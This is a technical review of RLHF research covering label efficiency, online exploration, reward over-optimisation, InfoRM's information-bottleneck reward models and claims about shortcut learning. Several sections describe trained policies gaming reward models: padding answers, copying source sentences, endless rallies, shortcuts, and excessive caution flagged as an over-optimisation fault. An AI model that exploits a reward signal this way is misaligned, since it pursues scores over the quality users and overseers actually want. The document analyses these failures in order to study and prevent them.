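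A developer that kept a copy of its model from just before RL could test whether RL added an ability. It could give both versions the same tools, search procedure and computing budget, and ask them to prove theorems that mathematicians first proved after the training data ends. The earlier version might need a little SFT first so that it can use the tools. If the earlier version also found proofs, but more slowly, RL would have made the model more efficient. If it found none even with a hundred times the budget, RL would have added an ability for a user's purposes.

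Researchers could run a finer test on smaller models by generating new kinds of problem and sampling 100,000 answers to each from the original model. If every answer to a problem is wrong, the model's success rate on it is almost certainly below 0.003%. They would then train copies of the model on easier problems only, one with correct rewards and the others with random rewards, format rewards or RFT, and test every copy on the hard problems. If only the copy with correct rewards succeeded, they could give the original model the correct working up to each step and see how often it got the next step right. If it usually did, RL had taught the trained copy to chain steps the original already knew. If the trained copy got a step right that the original almost never did, that would be evidence that RL had taught it something new.

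## How many human labels are needed

RLHF depends on human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. The experiments with a single training problem suggest that a model can improve a lot from little data if it already has most of the ability, and the early history of RLHF is consistent with this.

### From hundreds of labels to tens of thousands

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by asking people to choose between two video clips, each one or two seconds long. With 700 choices per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. One robot learned to backflip, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 choices made in under an hour. The labels for an Atari run would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for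 computing, so the team saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels further.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2. In one task, the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and people picked the best of four continuations. Training with 5,000 of these choices worked about as well as training with 20,000. Summarisation used up to 60,000 choices and worked less well, because the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred these copies to human-written summaries, so more labels of the same kind would not have fixed the problem. The team suspected that labellers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy.

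In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked more closely with their labellers and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries. People preferred summaries from the team's 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times larger. However, the comparisons took thousands of hours, and the team could not put as much work into written demonstrations for SFT.

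InstructGPT extended the method to general requests. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, so this result shows the value of SFT and RLHF together.

| Study | Task | Human labels | What one label is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | 700 per task | A choice between two clips |
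| Christiano and colleagues | Atari games | 5,500 per game | A choice between two clips |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Writing in a given style | 5,000 | The best of four texts |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Summaries | 60,000 | The best of four texts |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 64,832 | A choice between two summaries |
| Ouyang and colleagues | General requests | About 33,000 | A ranking of four to nine answers |

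### How a few labels can grade many answers

In the style task, the reward model was trained on 5,000 labels and then scored 2 million rollouts, or 400 for every label. It could do this because it learned a general scoring rule. Once it has learned that people prefer cheerful endings to gloomy ones, it can score endings that nobody has read.

A reward model's scores are useful only if they are accurate for answers that nobody has labelled. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and tested them on new ones. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, so eight times as many labels raised it by only a little over 3%. Each doubling of the reward model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8%. Disagreement between labellers limits how accurate any reward model can be, and the best one was already approaching the accuracy of a single person.

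Reward models also generalise fairly well to new labellers. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the group left out.

A small classifier can similarly reduce the number of human labels needed. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained one on 500 human preference labels and used it to label the rest of the dataset. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on human labels alone needed 1,000 to 2,500 of them, or two to five times as many, to do as well.

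These methods usually treat disagreement between labellers as random noise around a stable preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that a rater's preferences may instead shift with the rater's state. If so, collecting more labels could make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

### Which kinds of data stop helping

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues trained more than 20 models to find out which parts of RLHF benefit from extra resources. Their reward models learned from human preferences and from the correctness of mathematics and programming answers. Most of their tests measured reasoning or knowledge.

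Larger reward models helped modestly. With four rollouts per prompt, PPO raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average over five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3 with a reward model of the same size, and to 53.5 with one of 32 billion parameters. With sixteen rollouts per prompt, the scores were 53.0 with the smaller reward model and 53.6 with the larger. On a test of general chat, however, the smaller reward model did better, perhaps because the larger one had fitted noise in the human labels. Larger policies gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a policy of 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one of 200 billion.

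The team also trained on more than 200,000 prompts. Test scores rose quickly and then levelled off, even though the reward kept rising. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that RLHF performance fell when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and suggested that good prompts are scarce.

But prompts for the RL stage have no human labels, so the levelling off of gains from adding prompts is weak evidence about how many labels are worth collecting. Hou and colleagues gave the reward model more labelled data, using about 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each. It kept getting better at picking correct solutions as the number of questions grew, and new questions helped more than extra solutions to old ones. These labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result might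 not hold for preference labels.

### Collecting labels during training

The number of labels needed also depends on when people give them. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which has a fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, which can collect more during training. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting labels only at the start could lead to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, a program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on endlessly.

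In the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, offline labels worked as well as online ones for writing style. For summaries, people preferred the online model about 65% of the time. But continuous labelling complicated the software, and the reward model might already have learned from a labeller's poor work by the time anyone noticed it. The team recommended collecting labels in large batches between rounds of training.

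Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested how much better an online method could do. The Google DeepMind team started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already been through SFT, and compared four methods:

- **Offline RLHF:** The starting model writes all the answers for labelling. The team then trains a reward model on the choices and trains the policy with it.
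- **Periodic RLHF:** After every 25,600 choices, the team trains a new reward model and policy on all the data so far. The latest policy writes the next set of answers.
- **Online RLHF:** The reward model and the policy both get a small update after every 64 choices.
- **Information-directed exploration:** This is online RLHF with a measure of the reward model's uncertainty, which determines which two answers to compare.

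Online RLHF tends to improve for a while and then collapse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy avoids the collapse but gives worse results. The team's solution was a small change to the update, which they call an affirmative nudge. Without it, the policy update for answer $Y$ in a comparison with $Y'$ has the weight $p - \tfrac12$, where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that people would choose $Y$. If $p$ is 70%, $Y$ gets a weight of +0.2 and $Y'$ gets −0.2. The nudge adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to both:

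$$\text{weight} = p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, for example, the weights become +0.25 and −0.15. This upward shift probably helps because making a bad answer less likely does not control which other answers become more likely, and some of those may be worse. A positive total weight keeps more of the probability on text that the model already writes.

The team also tried updating the policy directly from the choices. This worked only somewhat better than offline RLHF, although reward modelling and direct training are equivalent under the idealised conditions that Swamy and colleagues assume.

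### Choosing the most informative pair

To measure uncertainty, Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which scores answers separately. Each network's score also includes the output of a second network with fixed random weights. All 100 learn from the same choices, so their scores become similar where the data is clear. Elsewhere, the scores still differ because their random components differ. The additions increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

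For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every network estimates the probability that people would choose one answer over the other. The algorithm picks the pair for which these estimates vary most between networks and sends it out for labelling.

Choosing the pair whose label would reveal most about which networks are right is different from choosing the pair whose outcome is closest to a coin flip. If all 100 networks give a pair a 50% chance, the two answers are probably equally good, and the label would not help to tell which networks are right. If instead half the networks give 90% and half give 10%, the average is still 50%, but a label provides 0.53 bits about which half is right. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The least useful pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.",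 while the most useful is "positive" and "Neutral".

Information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF using fewer than 20,000 choices instead of 200,000. Periodic and online RLHF also beat the offline method, so the selection of pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold gain. Another part may come from policy training, since the online methods mostly used the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers, while the offline method used random pairs.

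The exploration method is about ten times as efficient as offline RLHF per label but only 1.25 times as efficient per rollout. It samples 32 answers for each label, 16 for the labelled prompt and 16 for another prompt used only to train the policy. Offline RLHF samples four answers for each label, two for labelling and two for training. Exploration with 20,000 labels therefore takes about 640,000 rollouts, compared with 800,000 for offline RLHF with 200,000 labels.

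### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only 1 million labels to match offline RLHF with 1 billion. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each method's win rate against the starting model:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels. The win rate is 50% when $n = a$, and each tenfold increase in labels divides the loss rate, $1-w$, by $10^b$. Setting the two methods' win rates equal gives the number of offline labels that would match $n$ labels with exploration:

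$$n_{\text{offline}} = a_{\text{offline}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{explore}}}\right)^{b_{\text{explore}}/b_{\text{offline}}}.$$

If the exploration curve has the larger $b$, its advantage keeps growing as labels are added. When exploration labels increase from 20,000 to 1 million, a factor of 50, the number of offline labels needed to match their performance increases from 200,000 to 1 billion, a factor of 5,000. Since $50^{2.18} \approx 5{,}000$, the projection implies that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline RLHF.

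This makes the projection very sensitive to the fit. If the offline $b$ were 10% larger and the curves still matched at 20,000 and 200,000 labels, the gain at 1 million would be about 460-fold. The tenfold gain was measured, but the thousandfold gain is a guess that extends the exploration curve to five times the experiment's 200,000 training prompts and the offline curve to 5,000 times. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If offline RLHF levels off earlier, no number of labels would let it catch up.

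### A simulated rater

The preference labels in this experiment came from a reward model rather than people. The model was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair of answers, it calculated a preference probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and sampled a label according to that probability. The same model then evaluated the final answers on 1,000 new prompts.

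The simulated rater therefore had one stable set of preferences, and its errors followed the formula that the learner assumed. Real raters get tired, misread answers and disagree. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels on the robot tasks ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, and were more efficient on one task. Noise of this size would also affect offline RLHF, so it would not necessarily remove the advantage of exploration. But the pairs that divide the 100 networks may be harder for people to judge than random pairs, and finding out would require a test with people.

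The experiment also couldn't detect over-optimisation of the simulated rater, because any answers from the policy that the Gemini model rated too highly would have counted as wins.

### Other tests of choosing what to label

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses a group of reward models to decide which prompts need an outside label. The policy writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picks the best. If their picks differ widely, the prompt is sent out for labelling. Otherwise, the reward models label a pair of answers themselves, and only the policy trains on that label. With up to 30,000 outside labels, two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters did better per label than with three other online methods, though for one model the lead over the strongest method was small. A reward model again supplied the outside labels and was used to evaluate the main results.

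By contrast, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO. The study tested four models of up to 7 billion parameters, with several reward models and language models as judges. Active selection did not reliably raise win rates above those from random pairs, and it made each round take about 20 times as long. It did seem to protect one small model, Gemma-2B, from occasional collapses in general ability.

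The selection rules were very different, however. Oh and colleagues chose prompts on which the policy's answers varied most, then picked the pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward. The model predicts the outcome of those pairs most confidently, so labelling them may have added little information. The DeepMind method instead selects pairs by disagreement about the outcome, but this kind of selection doesn't always help. When Christiano and colleagues chose clips by disagreement among three reward models, results got worse on some tasks.

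### Why coverage matters

Theories of offline learning explain its weakness in terms of coverage, meaning how well the labelled answers represent the answers a good policy would give. One common measure is the largest value of the ratio

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the one that wrote the answers for labelling. Suppose the best policy always gives a certain kind of answer, but the starting model gives it once in 1,000 attempts. The ratio is 1,000. It then takes about 5,000 comparisons, or 10,000 answers, to include ten good ones. If early labels help an online policy to give such answers 10% of the time, the next 50 comparisons will include ten.

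When the labelled samples include few good answers, the reward model has little data for scoring such answers accurately, and the policy may exploit its errors. This could explain why offline labels were enough for the writing tasks but not for summarisation. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 probably wrote many cheerful sentences but few good summaries.

Collecting labels online doesn't help if the policy never writes a good answer. An exploration bonus addresses this by rewarding answers whose quality is uncertain. Suppose the reward model scores a familiar answer at 1.0, give or take 0.1, and an unusual one at 0.7, give or take 0.5. If the bonus equals the uncertainty, the totals are 1.1 and 1.2, so the policy tries the unusual answer. If people dislike it, its score and uncertainty fall, and the policy returns to the familiar one. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment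 with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) describes XPO, which adds such a bonus to online DPO so that the policy can find good answers outside the starting model's usual range. The DeepMind method has no such bonus and chooses only among answers that the policy has already written.

These theories are more useful for understanding what can go wrong than for calculating a labelling budget. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees for choosing which comparisons to label mostly cover the worst case and don't adapt to the difficulty of a particular problem.

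### A bound on what more data can do

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, based on stability. If replacing one training prompt with another barely changes how well the trained policy does on any prompt, the policy can't depend much on the particular prompts it was trained on. Its results on those prompts are then a good guide to its results on new prompts of the same kind.

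One theoretical result guarantees that the trained policy falls short of the best possible one by at most an amount of order $n^{-1/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of training prompts. Quadrupling the number of prompts therefore halves the bound.

The proof makes two main assumptions. The first is that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed numerical features of the prompt and answer. The second is that the training prompts cover the relevant features increasingly well, so that any part of a new answer's features that they miss shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. Human preferences may not satisfy the first assumption, and prompts on an unfamiliar subject could easily violate the second.

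The bound doesn't give the number of human labels needed, because it assumes that the true reward for every answer is known. In practice, errors in a reward model trained on human labels would add to the shortfall. To reach the $n^{-1/2}$ rate, the proof also uses $n^2$ optimisation steps if each step includes all $n$ prompts, or $n^4$ if each uses one prompt at random. For 1,000 prompts, that is a million or a trillion steps, respectively. Li and colleagues confirmed the predicted rate in small simulations with 24 and 32 features, but did not test it on a language model.

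## Whether compressing the reward signal improves generalisation

A reward model learns whatever helps it predict people's choices, and some of that has little to do with quality. People often prefer detailed answers, and detailed answers tend to be longer, so the model may learn to reward length itself. This error can be almost harmless when the reward model scores ordinary answers, but RL trains the language model to produce the highest-scoring answers, including some that the reward model badly overrates.

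### How over-optimisation happens

Suppose a model gives a good answer 49.9% of the time, a poor one 50% of the time and a heavily padded one 0.1% of the time. Good answers are worth 1 and the others nothing. The reward model scores good and poor answers correctly but gives padded ones a 2. The exact solution of the RLHF objective then gives these averages:

| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Average score | Average true value |
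|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

Moderate optimisation improves the answers, but stronger optimisation fills them with padding while the score keeps rising. An accuracy test on pairs of the original model's answers would barely detect this, because only about one in 500 pairs includes a padded answer. Kirk and colleagues' reward model stayed accurate on news summaries, but that result also comes from a fixed set of comparisons.

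Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known curves of this effect in 2022. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, trained a smaller proxy on its labels, and optimised a policy against the proxy. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *InfoRM* that the gold score in such experiments rises with the proxy score at first, then often falls while the proxy score keeps rising. In the 2022 experiments, larger proxies gave better final results.

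The problem remains unsolved in 2026, partly because fixing one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither change appeared without the penalty. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites earlier findings that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and harm performance.

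Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful fix from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows every answer's true reward. The difference appears only in what the newly trained policy writes. They surveyed 30 published fixes, and none was published with the evidence needed to rule out that the problem had moved.

### The information bottleneck objective

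Compression offers a more general remedy, because nobody has to list the biases. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 2000. Let $X$ be the input, here a prompt with its answers, and $Y$ the human preference. The method looks for an internal representation $Z$ of the input that maximises

$$I(Z;Y) - \lambda\, I(X;Z).$$

The first term increases with the information $Z$ carries about the preference. The second penalises all the information $Z$ retains about the input, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, while the answers themselves may take thousands of bits to specify, which leaves a lot of information to discard.

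For example, suppose people pick the more accurate of two answers 90% of the time, regardless of length, and the more accurate answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs. A representation that records only which answer is more accurate contains 0.53 bits of information about the preference. Also recording which answer is longer would add 0.72 bits to the representation but no further information about the preference, so the objective excludes length, even though length on its own predicts the preference fairly well.

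The method is less reliable when labellers favour length for its own sake. Length then predicts their choices even after accuracy is known, and a representation may keep it if $\lambda$ is small, because the objective does not distinguish good reasons for a preference from bad ones.

### How InfoRM works

InfoRM applies this idea to reward models. Its penalty is $I(X;Z \mid Y)$, the information $Z$ contains about the input once the preference is known. Since $Z$ depends only on $X$, this equals $I(X;Z) - I(Z;Y)$, so only the weight in the trade-off changes.

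Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for text, so Miao and colleagues optimise bounds on them:

$$I(Z;Y) \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Y \mid Z)\big], \qquad I(X;Z \mid Y) \le \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Z \mid X)\,\|\,r(Z)\big)\big].$$

Here $q$ is the reward model's prediction of the preference from $Z$, so raising the first bound amounts to ordinary reward-model training. In the second bound, $p(Z \mid X)$ is the representation of a particular input, and $r(Z)$ is a fixed normal distribution that does not depend on the input. An answer adds more to this bound the more its representation differs from $r(Z)$.

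The encoder is a language model with a new output layer. For each answer, it produces a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for every number in the code, then draws the number at random from that bell curve. A small network turns the code into a score. Each number adds a penalty, in nats, of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

A number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the penalty and carries no information about the answer. One with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits, so the encoder should use it only if it helps predict preferences. Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the pressure to compress, while a very large $\lambda$ would give every answer the same code and make the scores useless.

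### Results against ordinary reward models

In a simulation with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, the gold score kept rising with InfoRM but eventually fell with an ordinary reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, especially when the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. When the RL prompts came from a different dataset, results got much worse with the ordinary reward model but stayed fairly stable with InfoRM. This is the clearest evidence for the method because the gold model provides a known target, although it is more consistent than people are.

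The team also trained 7-billion-parameter chat models on real human preferences and had GPT-4 compare their answers. The table gives InfoRM's wins minus its losses, in percentage points. AlpacaFarm is the out-of-distribution test.

| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 42.5 | 40.9 | 21.6 |
| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 29.5 | 32.9 | 12.2 |
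| Several reward models combined | 19.3 | 33.4 | 12.4 |
| One reward model with averaged weights | 15.6 | 37.1 | 1.1 |

InfoRM won every comparison, but its margin was smallest on unfamiliar instructions, where it roughly tied with weight averaging. If its main benefit were better generalisation, one might expect the largest margin there. The tests may differ in how easily a policy can exploit the reward model, so the pattern isn't conclusive.

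### Detecting over-optimised answers

InfoRM's code also provides a warning sign. After RL, many of the answers that GPT-4 judged to be over-optimised had codes far from those of the SFT model's answers. Miao and colleagues turned this into the Cluster Separation Index. They group the RL model's answers into clusters $C_i$ by their codes, measure the distance $d_i$ from each cluster's centre to the nearest SFT answer, and compute

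$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i.$$

During training with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. A developer could stop training at such a jump, or use the index to choose $\lambda$ when no gold score is available. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) used InfoRM's code to check other methods for over-optimised answers, and found that combining or averaging reward models reduced them but did not eliminate them.

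GPT-4 checked for known faults such as excessive caution, repetition and ignoring the request. It also judged the win rates, so both checks could miss a form of exploitation that GPT-4 doesn't detect.

### Later work and an independent test

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) extended the method to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their direct tests of the reward models are the best evidence on generalisation. On four out-of-distribution benchmarks, InfoRM was more accurate than an ordinary reward model in all 16 comparisons, by 2.0 points on average. The average gain ranged from 1.3 points with Qwen2.5 to 3.5 with Llama2. On data similar to the training data, the two were about equally accurate. Compression therefore seems to help on new inputs, though the effect is small.

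It didn't remove the need to limit how far the policy drifts. On harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. It also lost narrowly with Llama3-8B. The team then added a penalty on the distance between an answer's code $z$ and the SFT model's answers,

$$\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are now the mean and covariance of the SFT answers' codes. This measure counts a deviation more heavily in directions where SFT answers rarely vary. With it, InfoRM beat the same opponent on both models. Part of the improved method's success therefore comes from staying close to the SFT model, with closeness measured in the compressed code instead of in token probabilities.

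The independent test, in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable. It used InfoRM to train two 8-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO. Averaged over nine benchmarks, one model scored 62.8%, the same as its baseline, and the other scored 55.3%, against a baseline of 55.7%. Most of these benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, which a better model of human preferences would not necessarily improve.

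The InfoRM paper tested whether flattery misleads reward models. It added "Yes, you are right." to some of the training answers, then checked whether the models would prefer a worse answer that opened with this phrase. InfoRM was more accurate than an ordinary reward model in all nine versions of the test, by 2.7 points on average.

Li and colleagues argue that general compression can't guarantee the removal of any particular bias, because its objective doesn't specify which bias to remove. Their own method penalises only the reward model's information about a specified bias, such as which answer is longer. It beat InfoRM in eight of the nine flattery tests and scored 66.2% and 59.3% on the benchmarks. A neutral comparison would be useful, since they were testing their own method against a competitor. The correlation between length and reward also fell only from 0.53 to 0.47.

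If a method corrects only the biases that someone has named, the policy may exploit one that nobody named, which is the same problem that Lamparth and colleagues found. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to avoid this by recovering the factors behind genuine preferences and training the reward model on those. They prove that these factors can be recovered without measuring the bias, if the data are generated in the way they assume.

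### What compression can discard

Compression keeps or discards a feature according to how much it helps predict preferences in the training comparisons, so it can discard features that matter elsewhere. Suppose that in 1% of training pairs, one of the two answers contains a dangerous medical error. People always reject that answer, and nothing else in those pairs predicts their choice. Tracking the error adds 0.01 bits of information about the preference per comparison but requires keeping 0.09 bits about the answers, so optimising the bottleneck objective removes it whenever $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.11. If half the comparisons in a medical service depended on such errors, the compressed reward model would have to guess on that half. An ordinary reward model might also fail to learn such a rare feature, but its objective would not penalise keeping it.

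An older dispute concerns whether compression explains generalisation in deep networks at all. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued in 2017 that networks compress their inputs during training and generalise better as a result. Saxe and colleagues replied that compression depends on the type of network, and that networks can generalise without it.

Part of the dispute is about measurement. If a network adds no noise and gives every input a different code, the code identifies the input exactly, so the mutual information between them can't fall, however similar the codes become. InfoRM avoids this problem by adding noise, but whether compression causes better generalisation remains open. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) describes the link between compression and performance as under debate.

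### Human judgement as a lossy channel

Cao uses the word "bottleneck" for something harmful. What a person wants, $U$, becomes a judgement in the person's mind and then a piece of feedback, and each step may lose information. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback can't carry more information about $U$ than the narrower step lets through. Call this capacity $C$, in bits. If $U$ is equally likely to be any of $M$ targets and each needs a different response, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

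$$\text{error rate} \ge 1 - \frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}.$$

With 1,024 possible targets and 3 bits of feedback, the error rate is at least $1 - 4/10 = 60\%$. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so Cao concludes that more labels alone can't reduce the error rate below it.

That holds only because the model gets a single message about each target and faces a new target at every decision. Four independent 3-bit messages about the same target could carry 12 bits, and the formula would then give no floor. RLHF often pools thousands of judgements about preferences that many people share. The proof also assumes that the prompt contains no information about the target, whereas a real request usually contains a good deal of information about what the user wants. The bound fits best when a model must guess a stranger's unstated wishes from a single remark. Cao reports no experiments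 and doesn't estimate $C$ for real labellers.

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, claims more generally that a model that learns only from people keeps a positive error however much data it gets. But one of the theorem's assumptions is that the model that best fits human feedback falls short of the best possible model by some amount $\gamma_H > 0$. The theorem concludes that the error stays at least $\gamma_H$ above the minimum, so it largely assumes its conclusion.

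The paper also counts random labelling noise as part of the floor. If labellers are right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of 101 of them is right more than 99.99% of the time, so such noise needn't leave a permanent error. A bias that labellers share does survive averaging, but it needn't change the outcome. If people overrate the best answer, they still choose it, so the paper's theorem that any human bias that varies between policies must lead to a worse choice is false.

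The experiments don't support the argument either. On real preference pairs, the reward models trained only on human labels scored between 35% and 46%, where guessing would get 50%. A lossy channel can reduce accuracy to chance but not consistently below it, so these results suggest a fault in the training or the test. Miao and colleagues got 70% to 75% from ordinary reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the source of these pairs. In a mathematics test, adding a second signal raised accuracy from 70% to 100%, but that signal was whether the answer was correct.

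The argument holds only where labellers share a blind spot. More labels from the same people won't correct it, as with the preference for copied sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries. A program that runs the code or checks the answer can correct such errors. Rodriguez Dominguez makes the same exception for outside sources of information.

### Whether outcome rewards favour shortcuts

In June 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026), used the bottleneck formula to argue that compression can harm generalisation. They consider a policy trained only on whether its final answer is right, and replace the preference $Y$ with the reward $R$:

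$$\max\; I(Z;R) - \lambda\, I(X;Z).$$

If a shortcut predicts the reward so well on the training problems that the real reasoning adds nothing, a compressed representation will leave out the reasoning, and the model will fail when the shortcut stops working. Training on more problems of the same kind wouldn't help, because the shortcut works on those too.

Chen and colleagues call this objective a "conceptual surrogate rather than the exact training loss", and suggest that gradient descent has a similar preference for simple solutions. The formula doesn't produce that preference, because a yes-or-no fact takes at most one bit to store, however hard it is to work out. They add the preference by separately assuming that shortcuts are much easier to learn than reasoning.

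The experiment used 472 competition problems, each in an ordinary version and a version with an altered rule, such as doing addition before multiplication, which makes $2 + 3 \times 4$ equal 20. It compared models trained on final answers with models whose reward also depended on each step. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Model | Answers rewarded: ordinary | Answers rewarded: altered | Steps rewarded: ordinary | Steps rewarded: altered |
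|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.0 | 38.1 | 69.9 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2 | 43.6 | 81.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.4 | 22.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |

Rewarding steps helped a great deal under altered rules. This is useful evidence for checking a model's working, but weaker evidence for the theory. The comparison has no results from before training, so outcome rewards may have preserved an existing habit instead of creating one. The "shortcut" is also the normal order of operations, which the models learned in pretraining. The team reports that a simple classifier could barely detect the altered rule inside the outcome-trained models, but those models still solved 22% to 44% of the altered problems.

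Earlier experiments have had mixed results. In Cruz and colleagues' film-review tasks, models tended to follow a wrong rule when it was easier to detect. In Chu and colleagues' card game, always counting face cards as 10 would have earned full reward in training, yet RL on outcomes still improved performance slightly when the rule changed.

### Three claims under one name

| Claim | What is narrow | Evidence |
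|---|---|---|
| Compressing a reward model helps it generalise | The reward model's internal code | Direct tests, with small gains on unfamiliar comparisons and mixed results after RL |
| Human feedback sets a floor on error | What people can judge and express | Proofs that depend on restrictive or circular assumptions, and no convincing measurement of a floor |
| Outcome rewards lead to shortcuts | The policy's internal code, by analogy | Better results from rewarding steps, but no test of compression as the cause |

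The three claims are independent. A reward model could benefit from compression even if human feedback set no floor, and a policy could learn shortcuts without compressing anything. None of the three claims concerns the channel from the reward to the policy's weights.
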